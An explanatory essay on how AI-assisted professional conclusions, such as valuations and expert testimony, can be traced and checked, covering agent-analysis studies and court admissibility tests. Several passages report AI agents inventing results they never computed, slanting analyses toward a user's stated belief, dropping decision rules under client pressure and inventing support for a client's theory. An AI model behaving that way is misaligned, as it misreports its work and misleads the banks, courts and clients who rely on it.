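# Evidence and Traceability Standards for AI-Assisted Professional Conclusions

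## What makes a professional conclusion checkable, and what does AI change?

A professional conclusion is an opinion that a qualified person signs and other people act on. A valuer states what a building is worth, and a bank lends against the figure. An auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, and investors buy shares without ever seeing the ledgers. Expert witnesses tell courts what caused an injury or how large a loss was, lawyers sign the arguments they file, and consultants advise boards and governments on costly decisions. The people who rely on this work can seldom redo it, so they depend on the signature and, ultimately, on the chance that someone better placed, such as an opposing expert or a regulator's inspector, could check it.

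That chance depends on what the signer kept. Valuers and auditors, for instance, must keep a workfile, the set of records that support a signed conclusion. A good workfile gives the conclusion traceability, meaning a reader can follow it back, step by step, to the sources, data and choices it rests on. AI systems now do some of the research, calculation and writing that goes into these files, though a person still signs the conclusion. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces its answer piece by piece. It can state things that no source supports. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as search, files and code.

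### Four questions

Someone who checks a signed conclusion has four things to find out, and each calls for different work.

1. Existence: is there such a source? A reference to a source that does not exist is a fabricated citation. A search of the right database usually settles the matter, and a clerk can do it.
2. Support: does the source bear out the claim? A real judgment cited for something the judge never held is an unsupported citation. To catch one, somebody has to open the source and read it.
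3. Method: does the reasoning lead from the evidence to the conclusion? This takes a person who knows the field.
4. Judgment: did a named person make the choices that the conclusion depends on, and can that person defend them? The finished document alone rarely answers this.

A claim has evidentiary support when its sources or data exist and give good reason to accept it. Courts have their own criteria. For example, US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 allows expert testimony only if it is based on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied.

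An invented example shows how a conclusion can pass some checks and fail others. A bank wants to know what a small warehouse is worth, and the valuer has an AI agent draft the report. The agent divides the yearly rent of $180,000 by 7.5%, which it cites from a market survey as the return investors expect from such buildings, and gets $2.4 million. The survey exists, but 7.5% is its figure for offices, and its figure for warehouses is 6.5%. The method is also wrong, because the agent should have used income after the owner's costs, and this owner spends $30,000 a year on repairs and insurance. The valuer used her own judgment for only part of the work. She visited the building and decided to value it by its income, but she did not notice that the agent had put in 7.5%, so nobody decided on that figure.

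With both mistakes corrected, the valuation is $150,000 divided by 6.5%, or about $2.31 million. The errors nearly cancel, leaving the signed figure 4% too high. Two careful valuers might well differ by that much, so anyone who judged the report only by its answer would pass it.

Suppose the agent finds nineteen recent warehouse sales, correctly works out a rate of 6.5% from them, uses the right income and reports $2.31 million, but the file contains only "6.5%, from market evidence". The conclusion is correct, but the bank's reviewer cannot tell it from a guess. A sale at that price next month would be reassuring, but a guess could also have come close to the sale price.

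### Product and process

A conclusion can be checked by examining the finished product or the process that produced it. For some work, checking the product is enough. In the clearest case, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. The proof, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

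The certificate rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the whole proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that there are several checkers because Lean relies on one small program, the kernel, to check every proof, and a bug in the kernel would hopefully not recur in a checker that someone else wrote.

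The machine checks settled the truth of the theorem well before people could follow the argument, and they did not require anyone to know how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files, and they finished without errors on 21 November. The readable guide he was writing with AI help, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was 265 pages long the next day and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

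A formal proof can be checked because it contains its own evidence. Rubinstein's checks found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so there is no outside evidence to verify. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets the numbers be zero. The same post covers a batch of AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). A reader who took that code as proof of the main theorem would be making the same mistake as someone who relies on a citation that doesn't support the claim.

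The evidence for a valuation or an opinion on what caused an illness lies outside the document, and a reader of the final report sees the analysis the writer chose but not the ones the writer tried and dropped. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much that omission can hide. They gave AI agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. A short paragraph told each agent which answer it believed, and every agent was instructed to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results at first, but the gap between them grew with each round, and the models they chose to report favoured their assigned beliefs even more. On the immigration question, a smaller gap remained after the researchers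 scrambled the data to remove any real effect.

Reviewers then read summaries about as detailed as a published article. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the reports. Three of them read each report, and a majority of the three passed it in 78% of cases. The 78% figure is uncertain because the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The two sides of each question passed the AI review at similar rates, so product checking did not expose the slant, but the logs of all 100 models did. The experiment did not involve property valuation, but a valuer who chooses three comparable sales out of thirty has the same kind of freedom, and a reader who sees only those three is in the same position as the reviewers.

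Checking a process requires provenance, a record of where an item came from, what was done to it, and by whom or what. Provenance also makes reperformance possible, which means repeating the work from its records to see whether the same result follows. Small omissions can prevent that. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, could reproduce 72 published coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and social policy. With the original code, both matched the published numbers. With only the description of the methods, exact matches fell to about 1% or less, although the agents got the direction and significance right in 69% and 78% of cases. Much of the discrepancy came from four choices that the published article and its supplement left out. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer"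 in the income column for one survey year.

### How models and agents produce work that resists checking

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text. Unless it uses a search tool, it looks nothing up, and it produces a citation the same way it produces any other phrase. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model of the time for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three tries, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, cannot be worked out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from its first stage of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but they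 point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Docket numbers and sale prices seem much like birthdays, in that a model has little pattern to work them out from.

Search tools help ensure that a cited document exists, since an agent can fetch a real one, but they do not guarantee that the agent uses what it fetched. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents data files to analyse. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports of results they had never computed, and others recalled the published answer from training and ignored the data. The researchers had to use an AI auditor with access to the full transcripts, because it could compare the reported numbers with the computed ones only there.

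The same question can also produce different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice of fragment. Setting it to zero does not always remove the variation. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a provider's servers process one customer's request in a batch with other people's, and a change in batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding. One different fragment early on can change the rest of the text. Engineers can prevent this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a small open model gave identical output 1,000 times in a row, but its throughput fell by about 61.5%. With a hosted service, the provider decides whether to make that trade-off, and an answer that repeats exactly can still be wrong.

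With agents, the differences add up over many steps. Bertran and colleagues fixed the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then ran close to 5,000 analyses. Their auditor rejected a third. Among the remaining analyses of one political question, some estimates were positive and others negative. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a similar spread, which remained after AI agents reviewed one another's papers. Human analysts also disagree, as 73 teams did on the immigration data, so disagreement alone is not a particular flaw of AI. The low cost is new. Miao and colleagues put one agent's analysis at about 15 minutes and $1.68, so a client who dislikes an answer can afford to run the analysis a hundred times and keep the result they prefer.

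A single request from the client, suitably worded, is often enough to change an agent's conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, but it stopped applying the rule that turned them into a verdict. It is less clear whether a stated belief is enough without such a request. Miao and colleagues found that it shifted results on the immigration question, while Alizadeh and colleagues found no shift in the overall estimates on the same question. This may be partly because Miao and colleagues compared the one model each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every model the agents ran.

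The pressure does not always move the answer in the direction the user wants. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collected 480 AI readings of statistical summaries under four kinds of instruction. When told to be brutally critical, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to hunt for significance in a study too small to show anything, it went wrong in all 30, mostly by concluding that there was no effect, which the data could not establish. When the data contained a visible confounder (another factor that explained the apparent effect), the conclusion held in all 120 responses, whatever the instruction. *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on simulated legal consultations, found cases where models adopted the client's version of events or invented support for a theory that favoured the client. In all these experiments, the wording of the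 request helped produce the answer, but a reader of the signed report would not normally see that wording.

Even a saved prompt may not be enough to repeat the work later. Providers may silently put a new version behind an old model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, and they also retire models. A lawsuit over a valuation can easily start years after the valuer signs it. By then, an opposing expert may have the valuer's exact prompt but be unable to run it on the original system.

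AI can also produce work faster than a reviewer can check it. One of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted its 100 models in about a quarter of an hour, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours. Lean can check millions of lines automatically, but no program can yet certify a choice of comparable sales in that way. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that as agents speed up, the bottleneck moves from producing work to auditing it, and that recording everything does not by itself make auditing easier. The usual record is an execution log, which lists an agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their outputs in chronological order. A reviewer, however, wants to start from a claim and work backwards. *LEDGER* therefore builds a claim-to-evidence graph, which links each claim to the sources, calculations and checks behind it.

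Such links need care, because something can influence a conclusion without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action but supports nothing. In the warehouse report, a log would correctly show that the office yield led to the $2.4 million figure, but this would not make the figure any better founded. A log can also have gaps, even if no one has altered it. Capture completeness is the degree to which a log contains everything relevant that happened. Kim and colleagues' recorder relies on signals that the agent software sends at each step. These signals may miss some of the tools an agent uses, so Kim and colleagues also keep a full copy of the session transcript.

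## How do courts decide whether an expert's opinion has enough support?

Trial judges face a harder version of the reviewer's problem. They must decide whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion, although neither they nor the jurors know the field, and they have little to go on beyond the expert's report and answers under questioning. American courts originally asked whether other specialists accepted the expert's technique. They now mostly ask whether the expert's reasoning holds up in the particular case. Courts in England, Canada and Australia ask overlapping questions but weight them differently. All these tests predate AI agents, but experts who use AI agents will still have to meet them.

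### The American tests, from *Frye* to *Kumho Tire*

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted to call a witness who had given him an early lie detector test, which measured his blood pressure while he answered questions. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the testimony inadmissible. It held that the party offering such testimony must show that the scientific technique behind it has gained "general acceptance" among specialists in its field. A judge can apply this test without understanding much science, but it keeps out good new methods until specialists accept them, and it does little to stop a witness who applies an accepted method badly. New York and several other states still use the test.

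The US Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test of general acceptance for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on an anti-nausea drug. The Court made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who must make sure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. It suggested that judges consider several factors: whether anyone has tested the technique, whether it has been through peer review and publication, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. General acceptance became one factor among several, and a proponent need not satisfy them all. If most valuers used the same AI tool to find comparable companies, it might pass *Frye* even though nobody had measured how often it picks the wrong ones. Under *Daubert*, a judge could ask for that error rate.

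*Daubert* left open how far a judge may look at the conclusion itself. The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) gave an answer. Robert Joiner, an electrician, had worked with transformer fluid that contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and his experts blamed the PCBs in part, although he had also smoked for about eight years. They relied on experiments in which researchers injected massive doses into infant mice, which then developed a different kind of cancer. They also cited four studies of people:

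- Researchers at an Italian factory found more lung cancer deaths than expected but saw no grounds for linking them to exposure at the plant.
- At a Monsanto plant that made PCBs, the increase in deaths was not statistically significant, and the researchers suggested no link.
- A Norwegian study of cable workers concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.
- The people in a Japanese study had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

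All of these studies existed, so a clerk checking the citations would have found nothing wrong without reading the studies themselves. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion where there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It added that a judge does not have to admit an opinion that only the expert's *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it", connects to the data. After *Joiner*, a proponent should be ready to show each step from source to conclusion, including why a result in mice is relevant to an electrician.

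The Court also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. As a result, two trial judges could reach opposite rulings on much the same evidence, and both rulings could be upheld on appeal.

Lower courts then disagreed about whether the gatekeeping duty applied to experts such as engineers and valuers, who rely more on experience than on experiments. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co. Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended that duty to every kind of expert. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect. His theory was that underinflating or overloading a tyre leaves four kinds of mark, and he concluded that a tyre was defective if he found fewer than two of them. This tyre showed all four to a limited degree, but Carlson judged by sight and touch that none was significant.

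The Court accepted that experts can often identify tyre abuse by looking at and handling a tyre, but it asked whether Carlson could use his particular test to reach this conclusion about this tyre. He claimed to draw conclusions from tiny differences in tread wear, yet he could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his first conclusions from photographs. His signed report relied on a single sign, the state of the wheel rim, and he introduced the two-sign test only later, when lawyers questioned him. The Court found no indication that anyone else in the industry used that test. It held that an expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as a practitioner in the field. For a valuer, that presumably means the care she would take in a valuation for a bank loan.

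### What Rule 702 requires now

These decisions interpret Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which the rule-makers rewrote in 2000 to match them and amended again in 2023. The U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) set out the current text with notes by the advisory committee that drafted the changes. The witness must have the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Beyond that, the proponent must show four things:

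- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge "will help the trier of fact", meaning the jury, or the judge if there is no jury.
- (b) The testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data". The proponent has to show what the expert relied on and that there was enough of it.
- (c) It is "the product of reliable principles and methods". The proponent has to defend the way of working, whether by tests, by professional standards or by explained experience.
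- (d) The opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. The proponent has to show that the expert carried out the method properly and claimed no more than it supports.

Experience can be enough to support an expert's opinion, but the committee wrote in 2000 that a witness who relies on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. A judge should not simply take the expert's word.

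The 2023 amendment put the burden of proof into the text of Rule 702. The proponent must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets each requirement. This was already the standard in theory, as the committee had said in a note in 2000, but many judges had admitted testimony with a thin factual basis or a misapplied method and left the jury to weigh those flaws. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), a law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its Reporter, explains that *Daubert* contains language supporting both approaches. Judges who preferred to admit evidence could quote its remark that cross-examination is the proper answer to "shaky but admissible" testimony, while the burden of proof appeared only in a footnote.

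The amendment also changed element (d), which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the method. Under the new wording, the judge looks at the opinion itself, so an expert who follows a sound method but overstates the result should fail this element. Lawyers often want experts to overstate. Capra quotes a judge's account of a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that how firmly an expert supported their position mattered when they chose one.

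### One damages opinion, three defects

An invented case shows how each element addresses a different problem. A small maker of dental scanners sues a supplier whose faulty parts drove it out of business, and the scanner maker's expert values the lost company at $50 million. She asked an AI tool for comparable listed companies and received six. She divided the value of each business by its yearly operating profit and got 7, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 15. She then multiplied the median, 10, by the scanner maker's yearly profit of $5 million. The supplier objects to her testimony. Suppose the opinion has one of three defects.

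*The data are missing.* The tool supplied profit figures for the two companies with the highest ratios, but those figures appear in no filing, and the expert cannot say where they came from. The opinion therefore fails element (b). Without the two companies, the median falls to 8.5 and the value to $42.5 million. The scanner maker might argue that four real companies are enough, and a judge could agree, since the committee's notes treat sufficiency as a question of quantity. But those four companies would support a value of $42.5 million, not the higher value in the opinion she signed.

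*The selection has no method.* This time all the figures are real, but the tool applied no stated criterion, and it returns different companies each time someone repeats the request. Three repeats give medians of 7, 10 and 12, which value the same business at anywhere from $35 million to $60 million. The opinion therefore fails element (c). Under *Kumho Tire*, the issue is whether this particular way of choosing companies is reliable. The scanner maker therefore can't rely on the fact that valuers everywhere use comparable companies, just as the Carmichaels couldn't rely on the fact that tyre experts everywhere look at tyres. No standard controls the tool's choice, and nobody knows how often it goes wrong.

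*The method is sound, but the expert misapplied it.* Her report limits the comparison to companies with yearly sales below $200 million. Two of the six, those with ratios of 9 and 11, have sales in the billions, and she did not notice. This violates element (d). If she removes them, the median rises to 11 and the value to $55 million. The mistake hurt her own client, but it still counts against her because the rule concerns how she reached the figure, not whom the error favours. If she also told the jury that no competent valuer could reach a different number, element (d) would exclude that claim too.

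Some complaints would not lead a judge to exclude her testimony. If the tool had overlooked a seventh suitable company, a judge who thought the other six were an adequate basis for her opinion would leave the omission for cross-examination. The committee gives the similar example of an expert who has not read every existing study.

The supplier's lawyers would need only the companies' names to find the first and third defects from the report and public filings. The second defect, the instability, is not visible in the signed report, which shows only one set of six companies. To see it, the lawyers would have to run the tool themselves or obtain a record of any earlier runs. If the expert had made four requests and kept the answer her client liked best, only that record would reveal it. Rule 702 gives a judge clear grounds to exclude such an opinion but does not itself require the expert to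 keep the record.

The burden of proof partly makes up for this. If the supplier asks why these six companies were chosen and the expert can answer only that the tool chose them, the scanner maker has failed to show a reliable method. A gap in the file should therefore hurt the party offering the opinion, at least once someone asks about it.

### England and Canada

English civil judges usually sit without a jury, so they have less reason to exclude a weak opinion because they can admit it and give it little weight. English law has therefore focused more on the expert's duties. The best-known list comes from *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), a shipping case. Mr Justice Cresswell wrote that an expert should give the court independent help, state the facts and assumptions behind the opinion, and include facts that count against it. An expert with too little data should say that the opinion is provisional.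 Cresswell also wrote that the other side should receive the calculations, measurements and similar documents that a report refers to.

Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules turned much of this into formal requirements. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client who pays, and the parties may use only the expert evidence that the case reasonably requires. The accompanying practice direction tells experts to give details of the literature they relied on and, where opinions differ, to summarise the range and give reasons for their own. They must also say who carried out any test or measurement used in the report, give that person's qualifications and state whether the expert supervised the work. This last requirement was evidently written for human assistants, such as laboratory staff. An expert who let an AI agent run the analysis would have no qualifications to list, but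 the requirement would still give the opponent a reason to ask about the analysis.

In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case about a home carer who slipped on an icy path, the UK Supreme Court restated when skilled evidence is admissible. The evidence must assist the court and rest on a reliable body of knowledge or experience, and the witness must be impartial and have the necessary knowledge and experience. The judges also stressed that an opinion's weight comes from the expert's reasoning, so a bare conclusion carries little. This is close to *Joiner*, although a British judge is more likely to discount an unexplained opinion than to exclude it.

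The Canadian test starts from *R v Mohan* (1994), in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the exclusion of a psychiatrist who would have testified that a doctor accused of sexual assault did not fit the profile of an offender. The party offering expert evidence must show that it is relevant, that the judge or jury needs it, that no other rule excludes it and that the expert is properly qualified. In *White Burgess* (2015), the court divided the test into two stages. The party must first meet the *Mohan* requirements, and the judge then weighs the benefits of the evidence against its risks, such as the danger that a jury will defer to it. The judge considers reliability in that weighing, and if the science is new or contested, the party must establish reliability at the first stage.

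In *White Burgess*, shareholders sued their company's former auditors, who objected that the shareholders' expert was a partner in the accounting firm whose work had prompted the suit. The court let her testify. It held that judges should exclude an expert for bias only if she is unable or unwilling to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that lesser doubts affect how much weight her evidence receives. This test concerns the expert's own attitude, so it would not easily catch the problem if a scrupulous expert's AI agent had received a slanted request of the kind that Alizadeh and colleagues tested.

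### Australia and the demand to expose the reasoning

Australian courts come closest to a rule of traceability. The leading statement is in *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), a New South Wales appeal. A worker had slipped on a staircase and won at trial, where an expert reported that the stairs were slippery. The employer appealed, and the appeal court reversed the decision. Justice Heydon set out what an expert must do before a court admits an opinion. The expert must identify a field of specialised knowledge and show training, study or experience in it. The expert must also identify the observed and assumed facts behind the opinion, and those facts must be proved. Finally, the expert must explain how the specialised knowledge applies to those facts to produce the opinion.

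If the expert in the damages example said only that the tool chose the six companies, she would not have explained how her own knowledge led to that choice. Her opinion would fail before anyone considered error rates.

It is less clear how much of *Makita* is binding. The High Court of Australia's *Dasreef Pty Limited v Hawchar* (2011) concerned Nawaf Hawchar, a stonemason with a lung disease caused by silica dust. Kenneth Basden, a retired lecturer in chemical engineering, wrote a report on how the employer could have protected Hawchar. Basden estimated in passing that the dust near the cutting wheel was a thousand or more times the permitted level. Under questioning, he said his figure of 500 or 1,000 times was "only a ballpark" to justify the type of breathing mask he recommended. He agreed that he could not quantify how much silica Hawchar had breathed in.

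The trial judge used it as a measurement anyway. He took 1,000 times the limit of 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre and divided by 50 for the protection of a perfectly fitting mask, which gave 4 milligrams. Half an hour of cutting a day then came to an average of 0.25 over a 40-hour week, above the limit. Had he chosen Basden's other figure, 500, the same arithmetic would have given 0.125, comfortably below it. On this calculation, the finding that the employer broke the limit depended on which half of a rough guess the judge picked. (The perfect mask was a generous assumption, so the real exposure may have been higher.)

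Six of the seven High Court judges held the estimate inadmissible for this purpose. New South Wales law allows an opinion "wholly or substantially based on" specialised knowledge, and nobody had shown that Basden's figure was. He had the expertise, but he had not used it to calculate this number. The same problem can arise when a qualified valuer signs a figure that came from a tool.

The High Court of Australia's summary of the appeal framed the issue more broadly, as whether an expert must disclose facts, assumptions and reasoning before the evidence is admissible. The six judges told courts to apply the words of the statute, and did not adopt *Makita* as a free-standing checklist. They noted that in ordinary cases, such as a specialist doctor's diagnosis, the link between the opinion and the witness's training needs little explanation. *The relevance of expert opinion* (2011), from a New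 Zealand law blog, points out that because the judges decided the case on specialised knowledge, they could leave aside a further point that Heydon, who had since joined the High Court, discussed in a separate judgment. Heydon would have kept distinct duties to state the assumptions, prove them and set out the reasoning. Practitioners seem to have kept using the older list. Mondaq's *Silicosis exposure High Court overrules the Court of Appeal*, a commentary for lawyers, names both *Makita* and the statute as the source of the requirements.

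Even meeting the full *Makita* list does not establish provenance, meaning how the expert actually reached the opinion, because an expert can meet it with reasoning written afterwards. Our damages expert could look at the six companies the tool gave her, notice what they have in common and write a persuasive paragraph about why she selected them. Others could examine that reasoning, and it might even be good, but it would not describe how the companies were selected. This concern predates AI. In *Kumho Tire*, Carlson's stated reason changed between his report and his deposition, and the judges could see the change because he had signed the report.

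### Where these tests stop

Judges seldom test an opinion that nobody challenges. The committee notes in the U.S. Code say that the 2023 amendment does not require a finding of reliability unless someone objects, and in *Kumho Tire* the Court wanted judges to be able to skip the inquiry where an expert's methods are "properly taken for granted". An opponent who does not know that an AI tool chose the comparable companies has less reason to object. Outside litigation, there may be no opponent. A bank that lends against a valuation, or an investor who reads an audit opinion, gets no hearing on reliability unless something goes wrong and someone sues.

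The tests also decide what a jury may hear, and an opinion can pass them without being right. The 2000 notes quote an appeals court to that effect and add that admitting one expert does not make a contradictory expert unreliable. This is sensible, since competent people disagree and juries exist partly to choose between them. Two opposed AI-assisted analyses could therefore both be admitted, much as opposed reports passed review in Miao and colleagues' experiment. An inadmissible opinion can also point to the right conclusion, as Basden's estimate did in *Dasreef*. The employer still lost that appeal because a pathologist's unchallenged evidence established that Hawchar's exposure had been intense.

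Cross-examination is supposed to expose weaknesses in the opinions a judge admits, but AI makes that harder. In *Kumho Tire*, Carlson admitted under questioning about his reasoning that he could not estimate the mileage, and in *Dasreef*, Basden admitted that his figure was a ballpark. An expert who relied on an AI tool's choice can explain why she trusted the tool and what she checked, but she has no reasoning of her own behind that choice for lawyers to question. If they ask the tool for its reasons, it will generate new text, which may not match whatever produced the first answer. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined" and that its unreliability may be buried in the program and hard to detect.

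Furman, a federal judge who chairs that committee, nevertheless reports its view that Rule 702 already covers a testifying expert who uses AI to reach her conclusion. The committee is still studying a separate rule for AI output that a party offers without an expert. It decided against adding a passage on machine evidence to Rule 702, partly because the rule is meant to apply to every kind of expertise. It had earlier rejected a special rule, drafted by Capra, that would have required a forensic expert's method to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", as shown by empirical studies. Members saw overlap with Rule 702, had trouble defining "forensic" and thought it unfair to single out one discipline. An AI rule for testifying experts would face much the same objections.

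The committee's reading of the rule is persuasive. Each defect in the damages example fitted an existing element, and a judge can already demand an explanation of how the tool behaved and exclude the opinion if none comes. The committee's position is less persuasive as a prediction of what judges will do. The committee itself says that many courts misapplied the requirements added in 2000 for more than two decades, and Capra says that rule-makers never know whether courts will follow a change. Appeals courts also review these rulings only for abuse of discretion, so inconsistent rulings can stand. A flexible standard also gives an expert little guidance at the start of a job. She can learn from Rule 702 that she may have to defend her choice of six companies, but not whether to save the tool's first answer when she asks for another.

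## What happened when experts could not account for the AI they used?

### A forgotten prompt

Charles Ranson, a damages expert in a New York trust dispute, cross-checked his calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. When he testified in 2024, he could not recall what he had typed into it or say what sources it had used or how it arrived at an answer. Judge Jonathan Schopf assessed this testimony in *Matter of Weber* (2024).

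Owen Weber claimed that his aunt, who managed a trust for him, should have sold the trust's house in the Bahamas long before she did. To measure his loss, Ranson assumed a sale at the end of 2004 that left $250,000, and estimated what that sum would have earned in a Vanguard index fund. Schopf tried Copilot himself. He asked for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021, and ran the same query on three court computers. Copilot returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

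Schopf conceded that the differences were small, but he thought that any difference called Copilot's reliability into question. That standard is harsh, because the three answers lie within about 0.3% of one another and a respectable damages estimate can easily be off by more. The test also measures only whether Copilot's answers are consistent. The fund's performance is public, but the ruling doesn't report a calculation based on it, so all three answers could have been wrong by a similar amount. Schopf then asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that experts should always verify them, and he inferred that its developers knew it needed supervision. They may well know that, but a chatbot could give the same reply whether its calculation was right or wrong.

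The lost prompt was a better reason for concern. Without it, the aunt's lawyers could not repeat what Ranson had done or find out whether he had told Copilot to allow for fund fees and taxes, and nobody testified on that point.

Ranson's client would still have lost if Ranson had produced a complete chat log. Schopf found no breach of duty by the aunt, so there was no loss to compensate. He had also found Ranson's figures unreliable before he considered the use of AI. Ranson had calculated damages from a date more than three years before the trust owned the house, and he did not know the difference between the two standard measures of damages. His second report left out the $485,000 that the house sold for in 2022. He had also skipped the full analysis, which he himself called the industry standard, because it cost too much.

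Schopf nevertheless held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should first go through a *Frye* hearing, which applies New York's test of general acceptance. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept AI tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that said so. Schopf contrasted this with a case in which New York's highest court had allowed AI-assisted DNA software after experts explained its formulas at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

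A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects that no special rule was necessary. An expert who computes investment returns in Excel probably has to hand over the spreadsheet, so an expert who asks a chatbot should hand over the queries. This is a good argument about disclosure but a less convincing one about reliability, because an opponent can inspect every formula in a spreadsheet, whereas a chat shows only a question, an answer and perhaps some working.

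### Scores without reasons

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, everyone could see the tools' outputs, but the expert who relied on them had trouble defending them. Roger Jackson, a doctor and inventor, had sued NuVasive, which makes spinal implants. NuVasive's damages expert used two commercial tools to assess how much the patents mattered. Derwent gave each patent a "Combined Patent Impact" score, and IPlytics, which its vendor bills as AI-powered, calculated a patent's competitive impact. Judge Richard Andrews rejected the expert's use of both, for different reasons.

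*Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information*, a note from the law firm Panitch Schwarze, quotes the ruling on Derwent. The expert admitted at his deposition that the score came from a proprietary algorithm and that he had no understanding of how it worked. Andrews concluded that this made it "impossible to test Derwent's conclusion" about what the patents were worth. He called this ignorance disqualifying on its own, and added that the tool's machine learning had apparently named the wrong company, Medtronic, as the owner of one of Jackson's patents. If the tool could get such an easily checked fact wrong, the expert needed some reason to trust its score, which is much harder to check.

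The expert understood how IPlytics reached its results. According to the account of the ruling in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025), his mistake was to give the tool's input factors equal weight without a reason that tied them to a patent's value. One factor was the number of inventors on the patent, which Andrews thought a "dubious" sign of value.

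A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose patent A scores 8 out of 10 for how often later patents cite it and 2 for its number of inventors, while patent B scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, A gets 5 and B gets 6, so B looks more valuable. If citations count for three quarters of the total, A gets 6.5 and B gets 5, so A looks more valuable. Anyone could repeat either calculation from the records and get the same answer, but doing so would not show which weights were right. The expert needed to justify his weights, perhaps by showing that they predicted the prices buyers had paid for other patents.

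Andrews treated the other side's expert in much the same way, which suggests that he was not ruling against AI tools as such. Four weeks later, he excluded part of the damages opinion offered by Jackson, according to the Delaware litigation blog IP/DE (2025). Jackson's expert had calculated a 3% royalty by comparing some of the patents with technology that Jackson had previously licensed, relying mainly on conversations with Jackson and another expert's views. He described the earlier technology with words such as "Products" and "Instruments" and never explained what it was. Andrews could not tell whether the two sets of patents were comparable, just as he could not tell what the Derwent score was based on.

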